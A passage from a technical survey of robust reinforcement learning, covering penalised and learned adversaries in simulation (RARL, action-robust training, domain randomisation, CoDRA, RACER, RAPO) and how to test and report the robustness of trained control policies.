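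$$\frac{A^4S^2}{\varepsilon^4\,(\min_s\mu(s))^4\,(1-\gamma)^{18}}$$

for $S$ states and $A$ actions. Halving the error takes 16 times as many steps, compared with twice as many in ordinary problems and eight times as many for Wang and Zou's smoothed method. Even for a problem as small as the three-state example, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression is about $10^{28}$. The bound applies to the best policy met along the way, and nobody knows whether the fourth power is necessary.

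### Penalising the adversary

The designer can make the worst case unique by charging the adversary for deviating from the nominal model $P_0$. With a quadratic penalty of strength $\tau$, the objective becomes

$$J_\tau(\pi) = \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\Big\{J_P(\pi) + \frac{\tau}{2}\,\|P-P_0\|^2\Big\},$$

where $J_P(\pi)$ is the ordinary value in model $P$ and the norm adds up the squared changes of all transition probabilities. If $\mathcal P$ is convex and $\tau$ is large enough, the expression in braces curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. The set doesn't have to be rectangular, and both conditions then hold.

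The required penalty weight $\tau$ can be very large. Suppose a working machine earns 1 per step and never breaks, while a broken one earns nothing until it is repaired, which happens with probability $p$ per step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a broken machine is worth $99p/(0.01+0.99p)$. This function curves downwards so sharply near $p=0$ that $\tau$ has to be about 980,000 to offset the curvature. The penalty for changing $p$ by one percentage point is then 98, nearly the full value of a working machine, so the adversary can change very little. A smaller $\tau$ might also give a unique worst case, but this argument no longer guarantees it.

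The penalty also changes the guarantee. The ordinary robust value guarantees the same minimum return for every model in the set. With the penalty, a policy with penalised value $J_\tau(\pi)$ earns at least $J_\tau(\pi)$ minus the penalty for $P$ in an environment $P$, so the guarantee weakens as the environment differs more from the simulator.

With a Kullback-Leibler penalty, the adversary reweights the nominal probabilities by $e^{-v(s')/\alpha}$, as in a KL set. The strength of the penalty fixes $\alpha$, whereas in a KL set $\alpha$ adjusts to keep the change within the radius. In the running example with values 10, 6 and 0, $\alpha = 9.25$ gives the worst state a probability of 0.38. If the values were 100, 60 and 0, the same $\alpha$ would raise it to 0.998. A penalised adversary therefore changes the probabilities most where the values of the next states differ most, and the change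 there can be far larger than any the designer had in mind.

### The open case of s-rectangular sets

In an s-rectangular set, the adversary's choices for different actions in the same state may be linked, so a robust action-value function may not exist. Dynamic programming still solves these problems efficiently when the set is convex, but it is unknown whether gradient ascent always finds the best policy. Kitamura and colleagues conjecture that dominance holds, and give an example where it does even though both conditions fail. In the example, one of two actions keeps the agent in a safe state, the other sends it permanently to a low-reward state, and the adversary decides which action does which. The best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2. The two models conflict at this policy too, but the robust value rises towards it from both sides, so the kink is at the maximum.

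Li sketches a possible proof for convex, compact s-rectangular sets but doesn't carry it out in full. The idea is to shrink the set slightly to one with rounded edges, where the worst case is unique, and then let the shrinkage go to zero. If this works, it should also cover nonconvex sets, because Grand-Clément shows that filling in an s-rectangular set to make it convex leaves the robust value of every memoryless policy unchanged. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a full proof or a reply to the counterexample.

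### One unknown load

None of the safe cases covers the delivery robot with a load of unknown mass, because its uncertainty set isn't rectangular. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that sets with shared parameters are generally not r-rectangular either. If the designer simulates loads of 1, 3 and 5 kilograms and trains against the worst of them, the uncertainty set is a finite set of models, the kind for which Kitamura and colleagues proved hardness.

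With one or two parameters, the designer can find the worst case for a given policy by trying a grid of values. Ten parameters with ten values each would need ten billion simulations. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) computes the worst-case model efficiently for s-rectangular sets and contrasts these with non-rectangular sets, where little was known about the adversary's choice.

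A policy's guarantee still holds if the agent got stuck. If the policy's value is at least 60 for each of the three loads, that remains true even if another policy would reach 80. The designer only lacks proof that no better policy exists, and can estimate the possible shortfall by training a separate ordinary agent for each load. Suppose the best possible values are 90 for the light load, 84 for the middle one and 71 for the heavy one. No policy can then have a robust value above 71, so a policy that reaches 68 is at most 3 short of the best. If the robust agent reaches only 40, it may be stuck, or no single policy may suit all three loads. Restarting from several different policies can help to tell which, but if every run ends at 40, both explanations remain possible.

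Another solution is to let the adversary choose separately for each state and action. This removes the suboptimal policies where policy gradient gets stuck, though the guarantee may be lower. In the three-state example the guarantee stays the same, because always taking A is still worth −0.1. Always taking B then has a robust value of −4.79, and every small shift towards A improves it. For the robot, such rectangular sets would make the policy more cautious.

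## Training against a learned adversary in large simulations

The methods described so far calculate the worst case from a formula, and many must search all states or draw several next states for the same action. This becomes impractical for a simulated walking robot with dozens of joint angles and speeds. Designers can instead train a second policy to disturb the simulator. The simulator applies the disturbances, so the agent's data come from something close to its worst-case model, and any ordinary policy gradient method can learn from them. Wang and Zou point out that this requires a simulator whose transitions the designer can change at will, and that nobody had proved that this kind of training converges to the best robust policy.

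### Two policies with opposite rewards

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the version on which most later work builds, known as RARL. With $w$ for the adversary's action, the two policies play the game

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\bar\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,w_t)\Big],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s_t),\quad w_t\sim\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s_t).$$

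Training goes as follows:

1. Both policies start with random weights. At every step both see the state, the agent chooses its action, the adversary chooses a force, and the simulator applies both. The agent receives the reward $r$ and the adversary receives $-r$.
2. The adversary's weights stay fixed while the agent improves over several batches of episodes. To the agent, the adversary is just part of the environment.
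3. The agent's weights stay fixed while the adversary improves in the same way.
4. The two phases alternate for a set number of rounds. The designer then discards the adversary and keeps the agent.

The designer decides where the forces act. In the original experiments, the adversary pushed a one-legged hopper's foot, both feet of a two-legged walker, or the middle of a pole that the agent had to balance on a cart. It could therefore apply forces that the agent couldn't. It also learned to apply them sensibly. When the cart moved fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of motion, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep it from falling.

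The adversary chooses its force based on the state, without seeing the agent's action. The uncertainty set is therefore s-rectangular, and the agent's best policy may have to randomise.

### The 2017 results

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with TRPO, both with and without an adversary, on five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. On four of them, the adversarially trained policies earned more reward on average, even without disturbances. The fifth task, balancing a single pole, was too easy to show a difference between the methods. The best policies from each method differed less. Adversarial training raised the best policy's reward by about 7% on HalfCheetah and 8% on the walker, and lowered it by about 1% on the swimmer and the hopper. Adversarially trained policies also performed better when masses and friction changed, and when a new adversary was trained against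 the finished policy.

These results made RARL popular, but in the 2026 experiments described below, agents trained with it often perform no better than agents trained without an adversary or agents trained on randomly varied simulators.

### Forces, actions or physical parameters

A force suits disturbances such as wind, but the designer has to choose where it acts and how strong it can be. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, let the adversary alter the agent's actions instead. In their probabilistic version, the executed action comes from the mixture

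$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(a\mid s) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\bar\pi(a\mid s).$$

In the probabilistic version, the adversary takes over with probability $\alpha$, which resembles a sudden push. In the noisy version, the robot executes $(1-\alpha)a+\alpha\bar a$, where $a$ is the agent's action and $\bar a$ is the adversary's. This resembles a constant resistance, for example because the robot is heavier than expected. With $\alpha=0.1$ and torques between −1 and 1, an agent that chooses a torque of 0.5 gets between 0.35 and 0.55.

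The designer has to choose only $\alpha$. Training doesn't need a special simulator either, since the adversary uses the same actions as the agent.

In the probabilistic version, the transitions always stay inside a contamination set with $R=\alpha$, but the adversary can send the agent only to states that some action could reach. This makes the agent careful where a wrong action is dangerous. With $R=0.05$, the contamination adversary made the delivery robot prefer the short route along the ledge to the 15-step detour. An action adversary with $\alpha=0.05$ can steer the robot off the ledge only when the robot is next to the edge. On the detour, the adversary can at most turn the robot back by a step. The short route is again worth about 0.59, but the detour is now worth about 0.85 instead of 0.40, so the robot takes the detour.

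The adversary is limited to what the agent could do itself. For example, it can't break the machine, because neither speed breaks it in the simulator.

Tessler and colleagues prove convergence for the tabular probabilistic version. In each round, the agent finds its exact best response, and the adversary moves a fraction $\eta$ of the way to its own improved policy. The error shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta+\gamma\eta$ per round. With $\gamma=0.99$, this factor is 0.99 for a full step ($\eta=1$) and 0.999 for $\eta=0.1$. The best policy doesn't need to randomise in the probabilistic version, though it may have to in the noisy version. *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty* (2023) adds an algorithm that achieves regret of the best possible order in episodic problems.

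For neural networks, Tessler and colleagues replace the agent's exact best response with ten gradient steps per adversary step, and they call the method a heuristic. With settings tuned on the hopper, the method beat DDPG on most MuJoCo tasks, even without disturbances. It did worse than DDPG on the single pole, possibly because the adversary was too strong. Some of the gain may come from exploration. On the hopper, the agent beat DDPG without exploration noise of its own, and the probabilistic version lost its advantage when the adversary did not act during data collection.

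An adversary can also change physical parameters such as mass or friction. If the adversary chooses them once per episode, the agent avoids the excessive caution that rectangular uncertainty sets cause, but policy gradient can then get stuck at a poor policy.

### Training on the average simulator

In domain randomisation, the simulator draws its physical parameters $\omega$ from a fixed distribution $\rho$ at the start of every episode, instead of letting an adversary choose them. The agent maximises its average reward over these draws, $\mathbb{E}_{\omega\sim\rho}[J(\pi,P_\omega)]$. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, so it avoids the instability of training two policies against each other.

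A policy with a high average return can still do badly in some conditions. Suppose one policy for the delivery robot earns 90, 85 and 35 with a light, medium and heavy load, and another earns 68, 67 and 65. Domain randomisation with equal weights selects the first policy because its average is 70, against about 67 for the second, even though its worst case is 35 rather than 65. EPOpt, a method from 2016, falls between optimising the average and optimising the worst case. It also varies the simulator but trains only on the worst-performing fraction of the episodes.

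Domain randomisation also covers only the variations its designer chose to include. In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee (2026) used it to train agents to balance a pole on a cart, drawing the masses from a wide range. Of the six methods in their main comparison, domain randomisation had the smallest loss under the worst tested combination of masses, 11.8 against 16.7 for the next best. This result was easier to achieve because the tested masses lay within its training range. Under the strongest constant push on the pole, a disturbance absent from its training, it had the largest loss, 53.6 against 28.8 for ordinary DDPG.

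### Cycling, collapse and narrow fitting

In a game between two learners, each improvement by one side changes the problem for the other, and the two may chase each other without end. Suppose a drone tilts by $x$, a gust blows with strength $y$, and the reward is $xy$, because tilting into the wind keeps the drone in place. At the equilibrium, both are zero. With gradient steps of size 0.1, the result depends on the order of the updates:

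- If both sides update simultaneously, they spiral outwards, and after 100 steps they are about 64% further from the equilibrium than at the start.
- If they alternate, they circle the equilibrium about once every 63 rounds and never get closer.
- If the agent leads and the adversary finds its best response after every step, with gusts limited to 1, the agent's reward is $-|x|$. The tilt then moves towards zero until it is within one step of it.

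In a training curve, cycling looks like a reward that keeps rising and falling without a long-term trend.

Letting the adversary respond fully is closest to the definition of the robust value, but it can hurt the agent in practice. In the probabilistic action-robust game, it doesn't matter in theory which side responds, but performance dropped when Tessler and colleagues gave the adversary more steps than the agent. One reason they suggest is that the agent got fewer updates within the same training time.

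The adversary can also overwhelm the agent. If a cart's motor can push with 3 newtons and the adversary with 5, no policy can hold the cart in place, so the agent fails every time and learns nothing. This can happen with smaller forces too. Zhai, Luo and colleagues (2022) note in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* that in systems that are hard to stabilise, a powerful adversary is easier to learn than a stable controller. The agent's reward then typically falls early and stays low. The problem can also be seen in the states the agent visits. When Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, plotted the states from RARL training of a walker, many had a low torso and almost no forward speed, so the robot spent much of its training on or near the ground.

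An agent may learn to beat only the opponent it trains with. If the adversary always blows wind from the left, a drone can learn to lean left permanently, and a gust from the right then knocks it over. Pinto and colleagues train the adversary along with the agent for this reason, but the agent can forget how to handle earlier opponents. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) uses several adversaries. If some blow from the left and others from the right, the drone can't rely on always leaning the same way. Overfitting to an adversary can be detected by training a new adversary against the frozen agent and checking whether the reward drops sharply. The original training curve doesn't reveal the problem because the reward there is high and steady.

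### A linear system that alternation destabilises

These failures can also occur without neural networks. In *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Zhang, Hu and Başar study RARL for linear systems with quadratic rewards, a standard test case in control theory. They observe that greedily alternating the two players' updates can easily destabilise the system.

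For example, a drone moving in one dimension has a position error that follows $x_{t+1}=x_t+u_t+w_t$, where $u$ is the agent's correction and $w$ is the adversary's push. The agent's undiscounted reward per step is $-x^2-u^2+3w^2$, and the adversary's is the negative of this. The $3w^2$ term penalizes the adversary for pushing.

Training starts without pushes, and the agent's best rule is then $u=-0.618x$, which shrinks the error to 38% of its previous value at each step. From a starting error of 1, the agent's total loss is 1.6. The adversary then trains against this rule. If it pushes with $w=0.6x$, the error shrinks only to 98% of its previous value at each step, and the agent's total loss rises to about 8.5. The loss grows without limit as the adversary's factor approaches 0.618, and above that value the drone flies away.

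If the adversary stops at 0.6, its action adds $3\cdot0.36\,x^2=1.08x^2$ to the agent's reward per step, which is more than the error subtracts. On its next turn, the agent therefore does best to stop correcting the error and let it grow by 60% per step.

The game does have a stable equilibrium, at about $u=-0.82x$ and $w=0.27x$, where the error shrinks to 45% of its previous size at each step. The adversary can't gain by destabilising this agent, because keeping the error from shrinking would incur a penalty of $2.03x^2$ per step and cause a loss of only $1.68x^2$. The same is true whenever the agent's correction factor is between about 0.71 and 1.13. The first round of alternation put the agent at 0.618, just below this range.

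One remedy is to start inside the safe range and take steps small enough to stay there, letting the adversary find its best response after each step. A NeurIPS 2020 review of the paper says the proposed method uses such a double loop, which keeps the controller stable against the adversary throughout training. *Provably Efficient Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive and Robust Adversarial RL* studies global convergence for an actor-critic method, also in a linear-quadratic case. The NeurIPS reviewer notes that few real systems are linear everywhere. Nobody knows the safe range for a walking robot with a neural network policy.

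### Making the adversary pay in proportion

Most recent work tries to restrain the adversary. In the simplest approach, the designer fixes a maximum force, or raises it on a schedule. Lee and Lee's method, CoDRA, instead changes the adversary's objective. Let $L$ be the agent's discounted loss, meaning its reward with the sign reversed, and $D$ the discounted sum of the squared forces. The adversary maximises

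$$\ln L-\ln D,$$

so a stronger push pays off only if it raises the loss by a larger percentage than it raises $D$. The agent still minimises its loss as before.

Taken literally, this objective can make the adversary too gentle. Suppose the loss is $L=c+kD$, where $c$ is the loss without disturbance. Then $L/D=k+c/D$, which is highest when the adversary hardly pushes. The actual algorithm adds 1 to the estimates of $L$ and $D$ when it scales the gradients, so the adversary pushes harder whenever $k>c+1$. This added 1 works like a trade-off parameter, although Lee and Lee present the absence of such a parameter as an advantage. If all rewards were 100 times larger, for example, the condition would become $k>c+0.01$.

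Lee and Lee trained 20 agents per method with the same networks, and compared CoDRA with DDPG, domain randomisation, RARL, both action-robust versions and training under random forces. They tested every agent under constant pushes and changed masses. When a small extra force can make the robot fall, the loss rises steeply, so the adversary gains more by pushing. This may explain why the results differ so much between the two tasks.

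On a double pendulum, where a fall ends the episode with a penalty, CoDRA had the smallest loss at every force. At a force of 4, its loss was 2.6, compared with 5.1 for RARL, the next best. CoDRA's agents fell in 8% of episodes, while the main baselines fell in 54% to 100%. At a force of 6, above the training limit of 5, CoDRA's agents fell in 78% of episodes and its lead over RARL was small. Averaged over all combinations of masses, its lead over the random-forces baseline was within the noise. On the single pendulum, where a fall doesn't end the episode, CoDRA was never the best method in the reported comparisons. Even without disturbances, its loss was 1.9, compared with 0.6 for both DDPG and RARL.

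### Easing off near a fall

RACER, a method by Wu and colleagues, restrains the adversary in dangerous states by changing its reward from $-r$ to $-(r+\mathcal R(s))$, where the risk $\mathcal R(s)$ grows as the robot gets closer to losing control. For the walker, for example, the risk grows when the torso drops below a height of 1.2. The adversary therefore has less to gain from pushing a robot that is already falling. But the two rewards no longer add up to zero, so an equilibrium of this game need not give the best robust policy. The designer also has to choose the risk thresholds for each robot.

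RACER addresses another problem as well. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates as a target, to avoid optimism. Under attack the critics can disagree strongly. If they estimate 50 and 30, the target uses 30 although the average is 40, and the error spreads to other states. RACER adds a penalty for such disagreement to the critics' loss:

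$$\lambda\,\frac{(q_0-q_1)^2}{4S},$$

where $q_0$ and $q_1$ are the two estimates and $S$ is their average size. With the chosen $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and values around 40, the squared disagreement has a weight of about $6\times10^{-7}$, while each critic's squared prediction error has a weight of 1. It is hard to see how such a small term could change the result much. Changing $\lambda$ did change the scores, but not in a consistent direction, as one would expect from random variation between training runs.

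The experiments covered four MuJoCo tasks, with five training runs per method. After training, a new adversary learned to attack each frozen agent:

| Task | RACER | RARL | QARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 300 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 | 254 ± 47 |
| Hopper-Stand | 190 ± 191 | 153 ± 112 | 145 ± 196 |
| Cheetah-Run | 310 ± 27 | 268 ± 52 | 293 ± 42 |
| Cartpole-Balance | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 497.8 ± 1.2 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |

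RACER builds on QARL, which trains the agent against an adversary that becomes more rational on a schedule. RACER has the highest average on every task, but the differences are small compared with the variation between runs. Its lead over the better of the two other methods is about 1.4 standard errors on Walker-Run, 0.8 on Cheetah-Run and 0.4 on Hopper-Stand. Two further baselines, CAT and MixedNE-LD, mostly scored lower, but they trained against a different kind of adversary, one that acted through the agent's own controls instead of through forces. Plain SAC scored 261 on Walker-Run and 275 on Cheetah-Run without facing an adversary.

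### Reweighting instead of pushing

*Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) presents RAPO, a method that gives more weight to simulators in which the agent does badly, instead of using a second player that pushes the robot. If simulator $k$ has initial weight $\rho_k$ and leads to next states worth $h_k$ on average, its new weight is proportional to $\rho_k e^{-\beta h_k}$. For example, if three simulators with different loads have equal initial weights and average values of 60, 58 and 50, then $\beta=0.1$ gives new weights of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.55. Domain randomisation would keep the weights equal, while a pure worst-case method would put all the weight on the last simulator. The designer limits the KL divergence between the new and old weights, which is about 0.1 in this example, and a search finds the matching $\beta$.

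RAPO also applies the KL formula to each transition. For $m$ next states drawn from the weighted simulators, the agent replaces the average next value with

$$-\frac1\eta\log\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m e^{-\eta V(s'_i)}-\frac{\epsilon}{\eta},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the radius and $\eta$ the inverse of the $\alpha$ in the earlier KL formula. A network predicts $\eta$ for each state and action. The correct $\eta$ maximises this expression, whereas the network's loss function favours low values of it, so the method relies on a separate bisection step to keep $\eta$ in line with the radius. Kim and Sreenath found that a version without the network, which searches for $\eta$ directly, did worse, and they blame the limited number of search steps. But bisection halves the remaining interval at every step, so 20 steps narrow it a millionfold. A comparison with a fully converged search would show whether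 the network is useful.

Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated walker, scaling mass, inertia, friction and motor torque separately from 0.5 to 1.5 times their normal values, with five training runs per setting. The baselines were PPO (a widely used policy gradient method), PPO with domain randomisation, EPOpt and RARL. RAPO matched PPO's return for scales between 0.8 and 1.2, and outside that range it kept a higher return than all the baselines.

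In another task, a quadrotor had to guide a payload on a cable along a set path. The harder test used a payload of 0.5 kg on a 1-metre cable, twice the largest values in training, and disturbances of twice the training range:

| Method | Crashes in the harder test | Tracking error, harder test (cm) | Tracking error, familiar conditions (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| PPO with domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
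| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| PPO | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

The tracking error excludes crashed flights, which makes methods that crash often look better, so RAPO's real advantage is probably larger than these errors suggest. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath base them on 20 episodes, which can only give multiples of 5%, not 12% or 16%. If RAPO flew only 20 times without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as about 14%. RAPO also needs more computation per step than PPO because it runs several simulators from the same state.

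### Leaving part of the reward within reach

Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the adversary's strength in every state so that the task remains solvable. Suppose the best achievable value from some state and action is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack. With a preservation level of $\alpha=0.6$, the adversary may use only attacks under which an agent could still achieve a value of at least $20+0.6\cdot80=68$. This rule may allow only weak attacks when the agent has to cross a narrow bridge, while it allows strong ones in open terrain.

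The level also determines when the agent should prefer a safer route. Roughly, it should switch when the gain in the worst case exceeds $\alpha/(1-\alpha)$ times the loss in normal conditions. For $\alpha=0.6$ this factor is 1.5, so a detour that loses 10 points in normal conditions but gains 30 in the worst case would be worthwhile. In a small grid world with altered transitions, an ordinary robust agent avoided the only path to the goal, while an agent trained with $\alpha=0.3$ reached it.

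In large problems, a critic learns how the expected return depends on the attack's strength, and the adversary uses the critic to find the strongest attack that the rule allows. But the deep learning experiments alter only what the agent observes. Schott and colleagues leave changes to the environment's dynamics for future work, so the results don't show robustness to an environment adversary.

Experiments on HalfCheetah show how an agent becomes fitted to one opponent. The researchers continued training an already trained agent under attack, with three runs per setting. Agents that trained against a fixed attack strength did well at that strength but poorly at much weaker or stronger ones. Varying the strength at random helped across a wider range, and the adaptive method with $\alpha=0.6$ did better still, both at every tested strength and without an attack.

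### The Taxi comparisons

The robust value methods have also been compared directly with adversarial training. In the Taxi task, the agent has to pick up a passenger on a 5×5 grid and drive to the right destination. Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning and robust actor-critic both received higher rewards on this task than an adversarially trained agent.

Both tests favour the winning methods. Taxi has only 500 states and six actions, so a Q-table needs 3,000 entries. A learned adversary that can choose any of the 500 states as the next one needs a table of 250,000 entries, which it has to learn by trial and error. Robust Q-learning only has to look up the lowest value in its own table, because the designer specifies the kind of adversary in advance, and the test uses that same kind.

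Wang and Zou also ran the rival method themselves, and authors usually know better how to tune their own method. The comparisons show that calculating the worst case beats learning it when the calculation is easy. They provide little evidence about a walking robot, where there is no table to search and the designer may not know which disturbances to expect. A fairer test on Taxi would tune both methods with equal effort and compute their exact robust values, which is feasible with 500 states. It would also include ordinary Q-learning with the lower discount factor $\gamma(1-R)$.

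### What is proved for neural networks

None of these methods comes with a proof that training neural networks leads to the best robust policy, or even that it settles down:

| Method | What is proved | With neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| RARL, 2017 | alternation can destabilise even linear systems | no guarantee |
| Action-robust training, 2019 | convergence for the probabilistic version with exact calculations | heuristic |
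| Domain randomisation | nothing about the worst case | no worst-case guarantee |
| Reward-preserving attacks, January 2026 | properties of ideal attacks | approximation without a guarantee |
| CoDRA, March 2026 | no formal robustness guarantee | no guarantee |
| RAPO, April 2026 | the robust update is a contraction, and small errors in $\eta$ have a quadratically small effect | no guarantee for the trained policy |
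| RACER, September 2026 | no convergence theorem | no guarantee |

Even if training converges, the agent's reward against its adversary is not a lower bound on its reward elsewhere, because a learned adversary has found only some of the allowed disturbances. If an agent earns 300 against its adversary, its robust value is at most 300, apart from sampling error, and a better adversary might reduce the agent's reward to 100.

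## Testing whether the trained policy is robust

To test a trained policy, we keep it fixed and look for the environment in the uncertainty set where it gets the lowest return. We can calculate this worst case for small problems, but for large ones we can only search for it, first by changing the simulator's physical parameters and then by training a new adversary.

### Small problems: calculate the robust value

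If the simulator's code contains the transition probabilities, as in Frozen Lake, the tester can use them directly. Otherwise, the tester draws many next states for every state and action and records their frequencies $\hat p$. For a total variation set, the calculation repeats

$$v(s) \leftarrow \sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma\min_{q\in\hat{\mathcal P}_\sigma(s,a)}\sum_{s'}q(s')v(s')\Big],$$

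where $\hat{\mathcal P}_\sigma(s,a)$ is the set of radius $\sigma$ around $\hat p$. This is the robust Bellman equation with the policy's own action probabilities in place of the maximum. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the values start at zero, they rise towards the answer, so stopping early never overstates it. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the remaining error after 1,000 rounds is below 0.005.

If the frequencies differ from the true nominal probabilities by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation for every state and action, the true uncertainty set lies inside the set of radius $\sigma+\varepsilon$ around $\hat p$ and contains the set of radius $\sigma-\varepsilon$. Running the calculation with both radii therefore gives a lower and an upper limit on the true robust value.

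Suppose the policy always runs the machine fast, $\sigma$ is 0.02 at high speed, and the tester has seen 10,000 fast steps without a breakdown. Hoeffding's inequality gives $\varepsilon \approx 0.014$ at 95% confidence, which puts the robust value between 23 and 61. An exact binomial bound, which is much tighter here, limits the nominal breakage rate to 0.03%, so the robust value lies between 33.2 and 33.6.

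The error margin applies to the model, not the policy, so the same samples can test any number of policies. A larger radius does not help with chi-square and Kullback-Leibler sets, because they exclude unseen outcomes at any radius.

### Large problems: sweep the physical parameters

For a simulated robot, the tester changes one physical parameter at a time across its whole stated range, and then several together. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis (2026) varied a hopper's torso mass and friction, first separately and then jointly. They took these parameters from Pinto and colleagues to avoid choosing ones that suited their method.

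Testing changes together matters because a delivery robot that copes with a heavy load or a slippery floor alone may fail to brake when it has both. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested two strong robust methods on a hopper with changed friction, mass and motor strength, plus pushes, noise and delayed actions. The combination lowered scores more than any of its parts did alone, and both methods fell below half of their normal score.

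The lowest average in a large sweep is usually below the policy's true return in that setting, because it is partly bad luck. If a policy's true return is 80 in each of 100 settings and each measured average has a standard error of 5, the lowest average will be about 67. The tester should rerun the worst setting with new episodes and report the new result.

### Train a new adversary against the frozen policy

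A sweep holds each parameter constant during an episode, while an adversary can time its pushes. The next test therefore trains one:

1. The tester freezes the policy's weights, so any ordinary reinforcement learning method can train the adversary with the agent's negative reward.
2. Several adversaries train with different random seeds and settings, all within the limits of the stated uncertainty set.
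3. The tester picks the adversary that lowers the return most and measures the return again over new episodes.
4. The tester repeats this for the policy from every training run.

If a constant push from the sweep reduces the policy's performance more than the trained adversary does, and the adversary could have applied that push, then the adversary's training has failed.

Testing requires several attacker settings because the best ones differ between agents. An agent can look robust merely because nobody tuned the attacker for it. In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) studied attacks on observations and found that the settings that produced the strongest attacker against one agent were often ineffective against another. They trained 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work.

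The last step matters because training runs can differ. *Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) describes training new adversaries against policies that had already been through adversarial training. Policies from some seeds withstood the new adversaries, while others remained vulnerable.

Another attack takes less compute because it needs no training. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) tests the policy by replacing each next state with the nearby state that has the lowest Q-value. If the Q-function is wrong about which states are dangerous, the attack will miss them.

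### Why surviving the training adversary proves little

The agent had all of training to adapt to that one opponent. In the contests between simulated humanoid robots in *Adversarial Policies* (2019), an adversary won 87% of its games against a fixed victim. After the victim trained further against this adversary, the adversary's win rate fell to about 10%. Newly trained adversaries then beat the retrained victim at least as often as the original adversary had beaten the original victim. They used a different strategy, lying on the ground and tripping the victim.

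A high return may also mean only that the adversary was weak. In *RRLS*, Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024) tested RARL agents and agents trained with Tessler and colleagues' noisy action-robust method, each against its own adversary. On HalfCheetah, the action-robust agents earned about 11,000 and the RARL agents about −70. But when masses and friction changed instead, the action-robust agents had lower worst-case scores than the RARL agents on all five tasks. Zouitine and colleagues warn against ranking the two methods by returns against their own adversaries, because these adversaries have different powers.

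### Why a failed search gives no lower bound

Returns measured in a sweep are only upper bounds on the robust value, like returns against a learned adversary. A walking robot that earns at least 70 at five friction levels might still slip and earn less at a level between them.

Random testing can't give a lower bound on the worst-case return either, because it may miss the worst setting. But if 300 randomly drawn settings all give a return of at least 70, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of settings drawn in the same way would give less.

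A grid gives a lower bound on the return only if we know how fast the return can change between grid points. If it can change by at most 10 for every 0.1 of friction, then it could drop by 15 between levels that are 0.3 apart. Such a limit is hard to establish for a walking robot, because the return can collapse as soon as the robot starts to fall.

### Which figures to report

| Figure | How to calculate it |
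|---|---|
| Nominal return | average return in the unchanged simulator |
| Lowest return found | lowest average return in any setting of the sweep or against any new adversary, measured again with new episodes |
| Average over the tested range | mean over all settings in the sweep, together with a list of these settings |
| Spread across seeds | standard deviation between policies from separate training runs |
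| Nominal return given up | nominal return of an ordinary agent with the same training budget, minus that of the robust agent |

The next table has invented returns for two policies that, like the delivery robot's, rank differently by average and by minimum:

| Friction | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.0 (nominal) | 1.3 | 1.6 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A (ordinary) | 40 | 88 | 95 | 94 | 88 | 81 | 40 |
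| Policy B (robust) | 70 | 76 | 80 | 78 | 71 | 75 | 70 |

Policy A has a higher average return but a lower minimum return than policy B. Policy B's return is 15 points lower than policy A's in the nominal environment and 30 points higher at the lowest friction.

The average also depends on which friction levels the tester picks. Suppose the tester adds levels of 0.5 and 0.6, where policy A earns 48 and 62 and policy B earns 72 and 74. Policy B then has the higher average too, at 74.4 against 73.6.

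With several training runs, the tester should find each run's minimum return across environments before averaging over runs. Suppose one run earns 40 on a slippery floor and 80 on a rough one, and another run does the reverse. Averaging the runs first gives 60 on both floors and hides that each policy earns only 40 on one of them. The heatmaps that Wu and colleagues use to show returns under changed masses and friction average over five runs, so they can hide such low returns.

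Percentage drops in performance should be reported together with the returns themselves. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* judges robustness by how much performance drops, and reports drops of 62.4% and 78.9% for two baselines in one test. By this measure alone, a policy that earned the same low return in every environment would count as perfectly robust.

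Returns can also leave out damage that matters to the user. In a drawer-opening task, Chen and colleagues found that an agent trained with domain randomisation matched the 99.6% success rate of a method with safety constraints. But the agent exceeded the joint-strain limit in every episode, while the constrained method stayed within it in 84%.

### The public benchmark suites

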